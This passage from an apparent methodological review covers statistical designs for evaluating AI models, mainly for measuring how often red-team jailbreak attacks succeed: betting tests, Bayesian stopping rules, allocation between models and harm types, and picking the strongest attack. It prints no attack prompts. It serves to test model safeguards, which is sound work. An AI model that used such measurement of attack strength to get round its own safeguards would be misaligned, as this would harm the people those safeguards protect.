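Another experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had checked its output on 81 notes in 28 categories, for 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst category, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor wasn't told which categories were weak, but learned to sample them more often. The betting method that did best in the first experiment also did best here.

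Rejecting the model's null hypothesis shows that the system scores below the threshold on some sizable group of cases. It doesn't identify the group, measure how badly the system does on it, or give the system's average score. If the auditor writes the cases instead of drawing them from real use, the group may make up less than 5% of real use.

Rejecting the auditor's null hypothesis shows only that this search method, with this budget, did not settle on a failing group. It is evidence about the whole system only if the method can eventually find any failure mode, and then only as the budget grows. An evaluator who reports that a model "passed" should therefore describe the search method and the budget. If the budget runs out before either wealth reaches 20, the audit is inconclusive.

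This kind of audit supplements a comparison of two models. It can show that model B has a serious weakness, but if A passes and B fails, that may only mean the search worked better against B. Estimating the gap between their average rates requires sampling goals with known probabilities. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that betting methods can handle such sampling, as long as no question's probability of being chosen becomes too small.

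### What the freedom costs

A test that allows stopping at any moment usually needs more data than a well-planned group sequential test. Sokolova and Sokolov compared a group sequential design with a betting test in a simulated clinical trial with two groups, a success-or-failure outcome and 20 equally spaced looks. When the treatment worked, both used about 140 patients per group on average, but the group sequential design had 86.1% power and the betting test had 72.3%.

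The gap depends on how often the evaluator checks the results. A group sequential boundary allocates its whole error allowance to the planned looks, while a betting test also protects against looks that never happen. When Sokolova and Sokolov checked the results after every patient, the betting test had the higher power. They recommend group sequential designs when the schedule is fixed, and betting when unplanned looks are likely or when someone may want to extend the study. The second situation is common in red teaming, where a developer may dispute a result and ask for another 100 goals.

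Allowing a test to stop at any time can also require more questions when comparing language models. Of Kotawala's 40 paired comparisons, 11 had too few questions for an ordinary test, and 14 had too few for a threshold that allows stopping at any time. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which ranks models by betting on every pair, reports only a small loss compared with a test at one planned look. Its method takes advantage of the benchmark being finite, so part of that result would not apply to claims about goals outside the list.

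### Converting a fixed test

An evaluator with a firm maximum sample size can keep most of the freedom to stop after any query, with less loss of efficiency. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) starts from an ordinary test planned for N observations. At each point, the method calculates the test's conditional power, which is the probability that it will reject given the data so far, assuming that the null hypothesis is true for the remaining data. This probability starts at α and ends at 1 if the test rejects or 0 if it doesn't, so the final decision matches the ordinary test's.

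In the paper's example with 100 observations, the ordinary test has 91% power. A likelihood-ratio test in the style of Wald has 79% power even when the true effect size is specified in advance, and 47% when the effect size must be estimated from the data.

The evaluator gets this validity without giving anything up, but can rarely reject early, because the probability rarely reaches exactly 1 before the end. Koning and van Meer propose using the probability from an unfinished test as the significance level of a follow-up test. If the probability is 0.6 when the budget runs out, the evaluator can later test fresh goals at level 0.6 instead of 0.05, and the type I error rate of the whole procedure is still at most 5%.

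Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, stop as soon as the probability passes a threshold below 1. This gives a few extra chances of a false positive, so the final test has to be slightly stricter. For a paired comparison, the procedure might go like this:

1. The evaluator plans for 100 discordant pairs and will declare A weaker if at least 59 go against it. If the models are equally resistant, the probability of that is 4.43%.
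2. After each pair, they calculate the probability of reaching 59 if the remaining pairs are fair coin tosses.
3. They stop and declare a difference if this probability is at least 89%. The type I error rate is then at most 0.0443/0.89, or just under 5%.

After 70 pairs with 47 against A, the evaluator needs 12 of the remaining 30 to go against A. The probability of that is 90%, so they stop. With 46 against A, the probability of reaching the same total would be 82%, and they would continue. After all 100 pairs, 59 against A are enough, whereas the bet with multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6 would need 64.

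In Holmes and Walker's main example, with about 500 observations, their test had 91% power, compared with 90% for the fixed test and 44% for a betting test. Its maximum sample was about 2% larger than the fixed test's, but its average sample was 20 to 25% smaller when there was a real difference. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary achieves similar results with five looks, but the evaluator has to schedule them. Lowering the threshold makes Holmes and Walker's test stop earlier but reduces its power. With 500 observations, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.1 cut the average sample from 384 to 244 and reduced power to 82%.

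The 44% reflects one betting test at one sample size. A betting test can also continue past 500 observations, while the converted test ends there. If the models are equally resistant, the converted test nearly always runs to its maximum unless the evaluator adds a futility rule. With two separate samples, the success rates are equal under the null hypothesis but their common value is unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate it from the data and find the threshold by simulation. Discordant pairs avoid this because each pair is equally likely to favor either model under the null hypothesis.

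### The Bayesian position

Many Bayesian statisticians consider these corrections unnecessary. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and update it with the data to get a posterior, which doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

Suppose attack 1 succeeds on 30 of 200 goals. One evaluator planned to make 200 attempts. Another planned to stop at the 30th success, which came on attempt 200. In both cases, the likelihood of the data at a true rate p is proportional to p³⁰(1 − p)¹⁷⁰. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, both evaluators conclude that the true rate is between about 11% and 21% with 95% probability. This suggests that an evaluator's plan for when to stop should not change what the same 200 results mean.

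Frequentists reply that error rates describe the whole procedure, including the stopping rule. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, a trial stopped as soon as the posterior probability that the treatment was better exceeded 97.5%. With 20 looks and a useless treatment, this happened about 13.5% of the time. To lower the rate to 2.5%, they had to raise the threshold to about 99.8%, which left power at 68.8%, slightly below that of the betting test.

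Both sides' calculations are correct. If true differences between models followed the prior, conclusions with 97.5% posterior probability would be correct 97.5% of the time, whenever the evaluator stopped. The type I error rate covers only cases where there is no difference, however rare the prior makes them. Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned peeking does no harm to a Bayesian whose prior states beliefs actually held before seeing the data, but they see a problem when the prior is a convenient default, as it is in most software. A developer deciding what to test next can reasonably rely on its own prior. A published claim that one company's model is safer than another's has to convince readers with different priors, and a limit on false claims is more useful to them.

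The two approaches sometimes give the same number. For example, the wealth of 5.9 against a 50% share is also a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favor one hypothesis over another. A Bayesian who tests a fair coin and stops only when the Bayes factor reaches 20 has a type I error rate of at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. This guarantee holds because the null hypothesis fixes a single value, and it can fail when the null hypothesis covers many values.

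Pilditch (2026) wrote a Bayesian program at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The program, described in *Knowing When to Stop*, stops testing when the credible interval for a score is narrow enough. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability. The program applies this rule both to repeated attempts at a single item and to a model's average over a task. Like the betting tests on a fixed list, it needs the items in random order.

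Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full, most with 200 items and ten attempts at each, and recorded where the program would have stopped. With 97% intervals five points wide, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The scores at those stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. For tasks scored as success or failure, which are the closest to red teaming, the savings were 59 to 84%. These savings are relative to a design that tries every item ten times, which was already wasteful for estimating an average, so an evaluator who makes one attempt per goal should expect to save less.

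Low success rates need more care because an interval narrows quickly when no attempt succeeds. In a simple model that starts with all rates equally likely, a 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide after about 80 attempts without a success. Pilditch's program therefore multiplies the width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%, so the interval has to shrink to one point, which takes more than 400 attempts in the simple model. None of the nine evaluations scored low enough to trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

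Even a one-percentage-point interval may be too wide to compare two resistant models. If their true rates are 0.5% and 1%, the program can stop testing both before it establishes which rate is lower. An evaluator who wants to know which model is safer has to apply the stopping rule to the difference between their rates.

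## Dividing queries between cells to measure differences

The precision of a measured difference between two cells depends on how the evaluator splits attempts between them, as well as on when the evaluator stops. An equal split is simple, but it is the best split only when outcomes vary equally in both cells and attempts cost the same.

### Neyman allocation

Suppose the evaluator makes n₁ attempts in one cell and n₂ in another, on separate goals. A single attempt in a cell with true rate p has standard deviation σ = √[p(1 − p)], and the observed difference has variance

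σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

One more attempt in the first cell lowers this variance by about σ₁²/n₁². If that attempt costs c₁, each dollar buys a reduction of σ₁²/(c₁n₁²). At the best split, the last dollar buys the same reduction in both cells, because otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving money from one to the other. Setting the two reductions equal gives

n₁/n₂ = (σ₁/√c₁) / (σ₂/√c₂)

The number of attempts in a cell should therefore be proportional to its standard deviation divided by the square root of its price per attempt. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on sampling. With a budget B, the variance of the estimated difference is then (σ₁√c₁ + σ₂√c₂)²/B. Spending the same budget on equal numbers of attempts gives a variance of (σ₁² + σ₂²)(c₁ + c₂)/B.

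| True rates, first and second model | Prices per attempt | Best ratio of attempts | Cut in variance for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 9% | Equal | 1.2 to 1 | 1% |
| 50% and 5% | Equal | 2.3 to 1 | 13% |
| 20% and 20% | $5 and $0.50 | 1 to 3.2 | 21% |
| 50% and 5% | $5 and $0.50 | 1 to 1.4 | 1% |
| 5% and 50% | $5 and $0.50 | 1 to 7.3 | 57% |

A 13% cut in variance lets the evaluator reach the same precision for 13% less money. If they spend the full budget instead, the confidence interval narrows by only 7%.

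The gains are modest because the standard deviation changes slowly with the success rate. It is 0.5 at a rate of 50%, 0.4 at 20% and 0.3 at 10%. If queries cost the same in both cells, no split can cut the variance by more than half compared with an equal split, even if one cell does not vary at all. The variance also changes little near the best split. At rates of 50% and 5%, a 60–40 split already cuts it by 10%.

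Savings are large when the expensive model is also the resistant one, as in the last row, because its price and its low variance are both reasons to give it fewer attempts. When the expensive model is the weak one, its higher variance is a reason to give it more attempts, which nearly cancels the effect of its price.

### What unequal numbers do to pairing

Neyman's formula treats the two cells as separate samples. When both models face the same goals, pairing can reduce the variance far more than a better split of queries. In the earlier comparison of models A and B under attack 1, with 16 shared successes, pairing cut the variance by 64%, while Neyman allocation would cut it by 1%.

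Running unequal numbers of attempts on two models loses part of the benefit of pairing, because a goal tried on only one model does not form a pair. Models A and D cost $5 and $0.50 per attempt. If their success rates are the same, a budget of $1,100 pays for either 200 attempts on each model or the Neyman split of 167 on A and 529 on D. The Neyman split also requires 329 goals beyond the 200 in the test set.

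If results on the same goal are uncorrelated across the two models, the Neyman split has 21% lower variance than 200 pairs. If the correlation is 0.65, as in the example with 16 shared successes, the split's variance is about 55% higher. The two designs have equal variance at a correlation of about 0.34. These figures assume that the evaluator subtracts one observed rate from the other. A more complex estimate could recover some of the loss by using D's extra results to adjust for the difficulty of the goals A faced.

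An evaluator can keep the pairs and still use the formula by treating one goal run against both models as a single unit of evaluation, as Hait (2026) does in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*. The evaluator then divides these units between attacks or kinds of goal, and σ is the standard deviation of the paired difference, which is +1, 0 or −1 for each goal.

The best way to divide goals between attacks depends on the evaluator's aim. Suppose the aim is to estimate the average gap between A and B over attacks 1 and 2, weighted equally. The paired difference has a standard deviation of about 0.28 under attack 1 and at least 0.49 under attack 2, where the rates are 70% and 10%. Neyman allocation therefore assigns nearly two thirds of the goals to attack 2. An evaluator who wants a verdict on each attack should instead assign most of the goals to attack 1, because a dozen goals would show which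 model resists attack 2 better.

### Learning the variances from a pilot

Neyman allocation requires the success rates, which the evaluator is trying to find. A two-stage design estimates them first:

1. Run the same small number of attempts in every cell.
2. Estimate each cell's standard deviation from the pilot.
3. Divide the remaining budget so that the totals, including the pilot, follow Neyman's formula as closely as possible.

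A small pilot can badly misallocate the remaining budget when one model is resistant. Suppose the true success rates are 50% and 5%, the budget is 400 attempts, and the pilot uses 20 in each cell. The pilot has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of producing no successes in the resistant cell. The estimated rate and standard deviation for that cell are then both zero, so the formula assigns all 360 remaining attempts to the other cell.

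The resistant cell ends with 20 attempts, and the variance of the difference is about twice what an equal split would have given. The usual interval formula does not reflect this loss of precision, because it also treats the resistant cell as having no variance. It gives a margin of about 5 points either way, although 20 attempts without a success are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%.

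Setting a minimum number of attempts per cell prevents this with little loss of precision. If every cell receives at least 100 of the 400 attempts, a pilot with no successes leads to a split of 100 and 300. That split still reduces the variance by 12% compared with an equal split, and the largest possible reduction is 13%. The evaluator can also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each pilot before estimating the rates. A cell with no successes in 20 attempts then counts as 1 in 22, or 4.5%, which happens to be close to the true rate in this example.

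For very resistant models, a pilot of any reasonable size gives little information about the variance. If the true success rate is 0.5%, there is a 37% chance that even 200 attempts will all fail. Results from an earlier version of the model may give a better estimate of the variance, with a minimum allocation to each cell in case the new version differs.

The evaluator can also update the allocation after every batch instead of only once. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) does this for AI judges whose scores for the same response vary between queries. Its method sends more queries to the responses whose scores vary most, and it had a smaller worst-case error than equal allocation on two non-safety datasets. Minimizing the largest error in any cell requires allocating attempts in proportion to σ² instead of σ. At rates of 50% and 5%, the split is 84% to 16%, which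 increases the risk of giving a resistant cell too few attempts.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) measured how many responses an adaptive rule collects before it has tried every prompt. On three benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the rule had tried every prompt by the time it had collected twice as many responses as there were prompts. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it needed up to four times as many responses as prompts, because it kept returning to prompts whose results were still uncertain. Until the rule has tried every prompt, part of the estimate comes from the prior alone.

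### Types of harm

A success rate over "harmful requests" combines fraud, weapons, harassment and other types of harm, and two models may differ on only some of them. To stratify, an evaluator fixes the number of goals of each type in advance, estimates the gap between the models within each type, and averages the gaps with weights that reflect the claim being tested. Chance differences in the mix of goals then no longer add to the error.

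Suppose half the goals concern fraud, where model B resists attack 1 better by 12 points, and half concern weapons, where the models are equal. The average gap is 6 points. In the example with 16 shared successes, stratifying by goal type removes only about 5% of the variance of the paired difference, because most of the variation is between goals of the same type.

The weight given to each type of goal matters more. Suppose a test set has 100 fraud goals and 100 weapons goals, but the claim is about an attacker who pursues fraud 90% of the time and weapons 10%. If the paired difference varies equally for both types, reweighting the results gives an estimate as precise as one from 122 goals drawn in those proportions. Drawing 180 fraud goals and 20 weapons goals instead gives the precision of all 200.

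If the types differ in variance or cost, Neyman's rule applies with the weight included. The number of goals of type j is proportional to

q_j × σ_j / √c_j

where q_j is the type's weight in the claim. Hait also gives the condition under which sampling in proportion to the weights is worse than sampling each type equally. With weights of 90% and 10%, this happens when the variance of the rare type is more than nine times that of the common one. Two models that behave almost identically on fraud but very differently on weapons could meet that condition.

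### One overall claim or a claim for each type

If the evaluator also wants to stop early, the design depends on how many claims the results must support. Hait compares two designs.

In the pooled design, the evaluator makes one claim, about the weighted average difference between the models across goal types, so they don't have to correct for the number of types. For each comparison, they pick a goal type at random with probability equal to its weight, run both models on a goal of that type, and add the difference in their results to a single confidence sequence, which stays valid however often they check it.

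In the stratified design, the evaluator keeps a separate confidence sequence for each type and combines them into an interval for the average. The evaluator can then make a claim about a single type, such as fraud, and can change the weights in the average after seeing the data. But with J types of equal weight, cost and variance, the interval for the average is at least √J times as wide as the pooled interval.

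With four types, each one gets a quarter of the goals, so its interval is twice as wide as one based on all the goals. The combined interval is the average of the four and is still twice as wide, because it allows for all four being wrong in the same direction. The overall claim therefore needs at least four times as many goals. Each type must also meet a stricter threshold so that all four intervals are correct at the same time, which raises the number further.

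The stratified design also changes the best allocation. With equal costs, the number of goals should be roughly proportional to (q_j × σ_j)^(2/3), which spreads them more evenly than Neyman's rule does. Weights of 90% and 10% give a split of about 81% to 19%.

Hait notes that an evaluator who needs only the average can combine evidence across types in sharper ways. The penalty comes from giving every type its own interval, and those intervals may well justify it for a developer who has to decide which safeguard to repair.

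### Using predictions without bias

Evaluators often know before a test which goals are likely to succeed, from earlier models' results or a cheap judge's ratings. Running only the promising goals would inflate the estimated success rate. If they instead draw goals at random with known, unequal probabilities, they can correct for the imbalance exactly.

Let N be the number of goals in the test set, p̂ the predicted chance of success on a goal, and q the probability of drawing that goal. After each draw, the evaluator records z = 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and calculates

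average prediction over all N goals + (z − p̂) / (N × q)

The final estimate is the average of this quantity over all draws. The first term is the rate the predictions imply, and the second corrects it. Dividing by q (inverse-probability weighting) compensates for some goals being drawn more often than others.

If four goals have predicted chances of success of 80%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the average prediction is 35%. If the attack then succeeds on the first and last goals only, the true rate is 50%.

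| Goal | Prediction | Actual result | Probability of drawing it | Estimate if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Success | 0.3 | 51.7% |
| 2 | 40% | Failure | 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 10% | Failure | 0.2 | 22.5% |
| 4 | 10% | Success | 0.2 | 147.5% |

The average estimate, weighted by the probability of each draw, is exactly 50%, even though the prediction for goal 4 was badly wrong. A single estimate can be absurd, such as 147.5%, so the method needs many draws. Every goal that might succeed must also have some chance of being drawn, and the evaluator must fix the predictions and probabilities for each draw before seeing its result.

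The best probability q of drawing each goal follows Neyman's rule with each goal as its own cell, so q is proportional to √[p(1 − p)], where p is the attack's chance of success on that goal. Suppose the attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt on 180 of 200 goals and a 50% chance on the other 20, for an overall rate of 6.8%. Correct predictions of these chances reduce the variance of the estimated rate by 33% even if the evaluator draws all goals equally often. Sending 28% of the attempts to the 20 goals with a 50% chance increases the reduction to 51%.

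Now suppose the developer has repaired the old weaknesses and introduced new ones, so that every goal has the same 6.8% chance. The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is 31% higher than if the evaluator had ignored the predictions and drawn goals equally. Red-team evaluators should take this risk seriously because developers change safeguards in response to known attacks.

### Savings on benchmarks

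The estimator above comes from *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026). They predicted each new model's answers from the results of 2,200 earlier models and updated the predictions after every question. Their sampling rule first favors questions that reveal the most about the new model, then those whose answers are hardest to predict. By default, 5% of the sampling is uniform, which keeps any question's chance of being sampled from falling too low.

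They tested the method on another 2,200 models and two sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, one of 9,500 and one of 12,000. With complete results for the earlier models, the method matched the precision of uniform sampling with a quarter to a fifth of the questions. Its advantage over the best simpler method that also used past results was a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. When they had no past results on a benchmark and borrowed results from another, the gain over uniform sampling was at most a factor of 1.32.

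None of these tests used safety data, and few red-team evaluators have results from thousands of models on the same goals. The intervals are valid only if the budget is set in advance, and even then only approximately, because they rely on many draws. The smallest budgets in the tests were 2.5% of the questions, which was several hundred questions, but 2.5% of a 200-goal test set would be five goals.

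*CELEUS* (2026) combines a similar estimator with betting, so the evaluator can stop at any time. A small language model predicts how a larger one will do, and the method samples the items on which the prediction is least certain. It needed 54 to 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method with uniform sampling to get an interval five points wide on two text-classification tasks and a general knowledge test. Much of that saving came from a better way of sampling from a fixed list, since a version with no predictions and no preference among the items saved 37 to 46%.

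*CELEUS* also includes a safety test on 99,442 prompts that may lead a model to continue with toxic text. Its method needed a median of 529 evaluations, 29% fewer than the standard method's 746. This figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose one setting after trying five values on the same prompts. The test used no attacks, and a five-point interval is wide for an average toxicity score of 4.7%.

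In its main experiments, *CELEUS* reduces the number of labels but not the number of queries, because its sampling rule needs the larger model's responses to every item before choosing which to label. That helps when human review is the main expense, but it would save almost nothing in the running example, where an attempt costs up to $5 and an automatic verdict about seven cents. In the toxicity test, *CELEUS* chose prompts using only the small model's responses, which could also reduce queries to the larger model.

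*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared several such rules in simulations, with no safety data, and found none that was best everywhere. Uniform sampling was often competitive. With one betting method, even a rule that knew every question's true chance of success took much longer than uniform sampling to reach a given precision. A bet must never risk more than the evaluator's wealth. If a question has a tiny chance of being drawn, its result would have enormous weight, so every bet has to be small in case that question comes up.

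### A cheap judge for two versions

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) addresses the same problem for paired comparisons. A developer wants to know whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance between two versions of a model. An AI judge assesses both versions on every prompt, and people label a selected few. The estimator has the same form as before, applied to the paired difference.

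Neyman allocation rarely selects prompts on which the judge is confident. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered correctly. A human label could still show that only the old version did, and because the evaluator divides by the small probability of selecting the prompt, this one label would change the estimate greatly. The evaluator must therefore keep the bets small, even if no such label ever appears. In the researchers' simulations, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% made this problem worse and increased the number of labels required under Neyman allocation.

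Their solution is to select each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. This needed fewer labels than the other methods in simulations and on two datasets of question answering and general knowledge, but they did not test it on safety data. Zhou and colleagues also cite a result that correcting a judge's predictions saves at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

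### Long conversations

Random selection with known probabilities also helps when attempts differ in length. Suppose an attack may take up to 50 exchanges with the target model, so running all 200 goals to the limit could take 10,000 exchanges. Stopping every conversation after five exchanges would reduce that maximum to 1,000, but we would not observe any later successes.

The evaluator can instead run all 200 conversations for five exchanges and continue a random quarter of those that have not succeeded. If 20 succeed early, 45 of the remaining 180 continue. If nine of those 45 succeed, each counts four times, and the estimated success rate within 50 exchanges is (20 + 36)/200 = 28%. This takes at most 3,025 exchanges. The Kaplan–Meier estimator gives the same 28% here, but weighting also lets the evaluator continue promising conversations more often than others, provided they record each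 conversation's probability of being continued.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses this idea to predict how many steps an AI agent will need to finish a task. Before each task, the method sets an upper limit on steps that should hold for 90% of tasks. It decides at random whether to run the agent up to that limit or not at all, with probabilities that keep average spending within the budget. When it skips a task, it uses a prediction in place of the missing result, and the weights correct for the prediction's errors. In tests on programming, document retrieval and following instructions, the limits held for close to 90% of tasks and were tighter than those from weighting alone.

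Lotan and colleagues suggest that the method could also predict how many steps an agent takes before it does something unsafe, but they did not test this. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) divides a fixed budget of responses among prompts to find a lower limit on how many responses a model will give to a single prompt before an unsafe one.

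## Dropping cells to find the weakest model or strongest attack

An evaluator who only needs to find the strongest attack or the weakest model doesn't have to measure every difference precisely. Once an attack is clearly not the strongest, the evaluator can drop it and spend the money on the attacks that still might be. Statisticians call the problem of finding the best option best-arm identification, because they compare the options to the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts.

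The problem has two forms. In the fixed-confidence form, the evaluator chooses an acceptable error probability, such as 5%, and continues testing until they can name the best option with that confidence. In the fixed-budget form, they choose the number of attempts and name the most likely winner when those run out. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, call the fixed-budget form "unverifiable", because the evaluator doesn't learn how likely the chosen option is to be right. The fixed-confidence form limits the probability of error, but the evaluator can't know in advance how many attempts it will take.

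### Why near-ties dominate the cost

The number of attempts needed to tell two success rates apart grows with 1/gap². To find the strongest of several attacks, the evaluator has to separate each of the others from it, so the total grows roughly with

H = sum of 1/gap² over all the other attacks

where each gap is measured from the strongest attack. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that H gives the order of magnitude of the attempts required, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

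Suppose eight attacks have true success rates of 30%, 24%, 20%, 15%, 12%, 10%, 8% and 5% against one model. H is about 515, and the 24% attack alone contributes 278. If that attack's rate were 28%, H would rise to about 2,740, and its near-tie with the best attack would account for 91% of the total.

In the fixed-confidence form, H is multiplied by a term for the confidence required, log(1/δ), where δ is the accepted error probability. Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, settled what else the evaluator must pay for not knowing the gaps. They proved that the lowest achievable cost is, up to a constant factor,

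H × [log(1/δ) + gap entropy]

and that a single method can reach it, apart from a small extra term for separating the top two options. Gap entropy measures how evenly H is spread over gaps of different sizes. It is zero if all the gaps are similar. In the example it is about 1.1, while log(1/0.05) is 3.0, so near-ties matter far more than the variety of the gaps.

### Successive elimination

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple fixed-confidence method:

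1. Start with all the attacks and choose δ.
2. Draw a goal at random and run every surviving attack on it once.
3. Update each survivor's success rate and confidence interval.
4. Drop every attack whose upper limit is below the leader's lower limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one attack is left.

The evaluator checks the intervals after every goal, so they must come from confidence sequences, which stay valid however often they are checked. If every interval always contains the true rate, the strongest attack's interval can never lie entirely below another's, so the method never drops it. The method therefore identifies the strongest attack with probability at least 1 − δ for any true rates with a single best attack. All remaining attacks face the same goals, so the evaluator also keeps the benefit of pairing.

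Even-Dar and colleagues' original intervals extend √[ln(cnt²/δ)/t] on either side of the observed rate, where n is the number of attacks, t is the number of attempts so far with each remaining attack, and c is a constant above 4. These intervals are so wide that the evaluator in the example would need about 1,300 attempts per attack before dropping even the 5% attack. Betting confidence sequences are much narrower. The next table shows roughly when they would eliminate each attack at δ = 0.05 if the observed rates matched the true ones.

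| True rate | Gap to the strongest | 1/gap² | Attempts with this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | – | – | 4,000 |
| 24% | 6 points | 278 | 4,000 |
| 20% | 10 points | 100 | 1,280 |
| 15% | 15 points | 44 | 500 |
| 12% | 18 points | 31 | 320 |
| 10% | 20 points | 25 | 240 |
| 8% | 22 points | 21 | 190 |
| 5% | 25 points | 16 | 130 |

The total is about 10,700 attempts, compared with 32,000 if the evaluator kept running all eight attacks until the winner was clear. But the top two attacks account for 8,000 of these, so at $3 per attempt, the evaluator would spend about $24,000 to learn which of two fairly similar attacks is stronger. Testing the difference between the two directly, by betting on discordant pairs, would probably cost less than running both until their separate intervals no longer overlap.

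Setting a tolerance saves more attempts. If any attack within five points of the strongest is acceptable, the evaluator can stop after about 1,100 attempts with each of the last three remaining attacks, or about 4,700 in all. A tolerance also prevents an exact tie from keeping the method running forever.

*Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting* (Jamieson and Nowak) compares elimination with LUCB, which runs only the current leader and the rival with the highest upper confidence limit instead of all the survivors. In theory, the two methods need similar numbers of samples. In a simulation with six options, however, LUCB concentrated on the best option early, while elimination gave little sign of which was best until late. LUCB may therefore suit an evaluator who might have to stop before the test is finished.

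### Sequential halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced sequential halving for the fixed-budget version of the problem. The evaluator divides the budget equally among the rounds, divides each round's share equally among the surviving attacks, and drops the less successful half after each round. Eight attacks take three rounds, so a budget of 2,400 attempts allows 800 per round.

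| Round | Surviving attacks | Attempts with each | Running total for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 700 |

A balanced grid would divide the same 2,400 attempts evenly, giving each attack 300. Sequential halving gives the four weakest attacks 100 each and the two finalists 700 each. At one attempt per goal, each finalist needs 700 goals. An evaluator with only 200 goals would have to repeat them, and repeated attempts add less information about goals outside the list than attempts on new goals would.

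With the eight success rates above and separate goals for each attack, an evaluator would identify the strongest attack about 95% of the time with a balanced grid and about 97% of the time with the original form of sequential halving. Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, point out that the original form ranks options using only the current round's results. Ranking them on all results so far would raise the 97% to more than 99%. A balanced grid would need about 5,600 attempts to match that.

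The formal guarantee is much weaker. Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh (2016), in *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give this upper limit on the probability of naming the wrong option, with K options and T attempts:

3 × log₂K × exp[−T / (8 × H₂ × log₂K)]

H₂, which is related to H, is found by ranking the options from strongest to weakest, dividing each option's rank by its squared gap, and taking the largest result. In the example, H₂ is 556 and the limit is 7.5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 5% would take about 69,000 attempts. The formula shows that errors become exponentially rarer as the budget grows, but an evaluator should plan the budget by simulating plausible success rates.

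Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) proved in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* that, on some problems, any fixed-budget method needs a budget larger by a factor of order log K than it would if the evaluator knew the problem's difficulty, H, beforehand. Khair and Komiyama add that no fixed-budget method is best on every problem, whereas some fixed-confidence methods are, at least when the accepted error probability is very small.

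Khair and Komiyama improve an older method, successive rejects, which drops one option at a time and keeps all earlier results. With eight attacks and 2,400 attempts in total, the original schedule drops the first attack after trying each one 135 times and gives each finalist 540 attempts. The new schedule drops the first after 64 tries each and gives each finalist 784. For normally distributed data, they prove that the new schedule's errors fall at no less than 11/12 of the best possible rate in the worst case, after adjusting for H. For the original schedule, that fraction approaches a quarter as the number of options grows. The new schedule had lower error in many of their experiments, but in one setting it eliminated the best option early too often. In red teaming, early eliminations are especially risky if the first goals are all of one type, because an attack that works badly on fraud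 may work well on weapons.

Near-ties remain hard for any method. If the second attack's rate were 28% instead of 24%, sequential halving with all results kept would identify the strongest attack about 79% of the time, and the balanced grid about 71%. In most of these mistakes, the chosen attack's success rate would be only two points below the best. Zhao and colleagues prove a separate limit on the probability that sequential halving returns an option more than a chosen distance below the best. The method does not need that distance as an input, and the task is easier when several options are nearly best.

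To find the weakest model instead, the evaluator treats each model as an option and draws an attack at random for each attempt, using the attack weights stated in the claim. If the claim concerns each model's strongest attack, the evaluator needs a separate search for every model, with equal budgets, because a longer search tends to find a stronger attack. Dropping options saves less when there are few of them. Audibert and colleagues note that with only two options, the best plan is to split attempts equally.

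Prices matter too, since an attempt on model A costs ten times as much as one on model D. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) accounts for such differences when choosing which models to compare next. It assumes that one model beats every other in head-to-head comparisons.

### Trials with several treatments

Medical researchers drop options more cautiously. A multi-arm multi-stage trial compares several treatments with a common control group. At each planned look, the researchers compare every remaining treatment with the control and drop those that seem unlikely to be better. Some designs also let them stop early when a treatment is clearly better.

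In red teaming, the control could be a model's current safeguard, and the treatments could be three proposed replacements. The evaluator would test all four safeguards with the same attack and the same goals. After the first 100 goals, they might drop a replacement that blocked no more attempts than the current safeguard.

Sharing the control saves money even without interim looks. According to *Multi-arm multi-stage trials can improve the efficiency of finding effective treatments*, a case study on stroke, a trial of three treatments with a shared control needs around 15% fewer patients than three separate trials.

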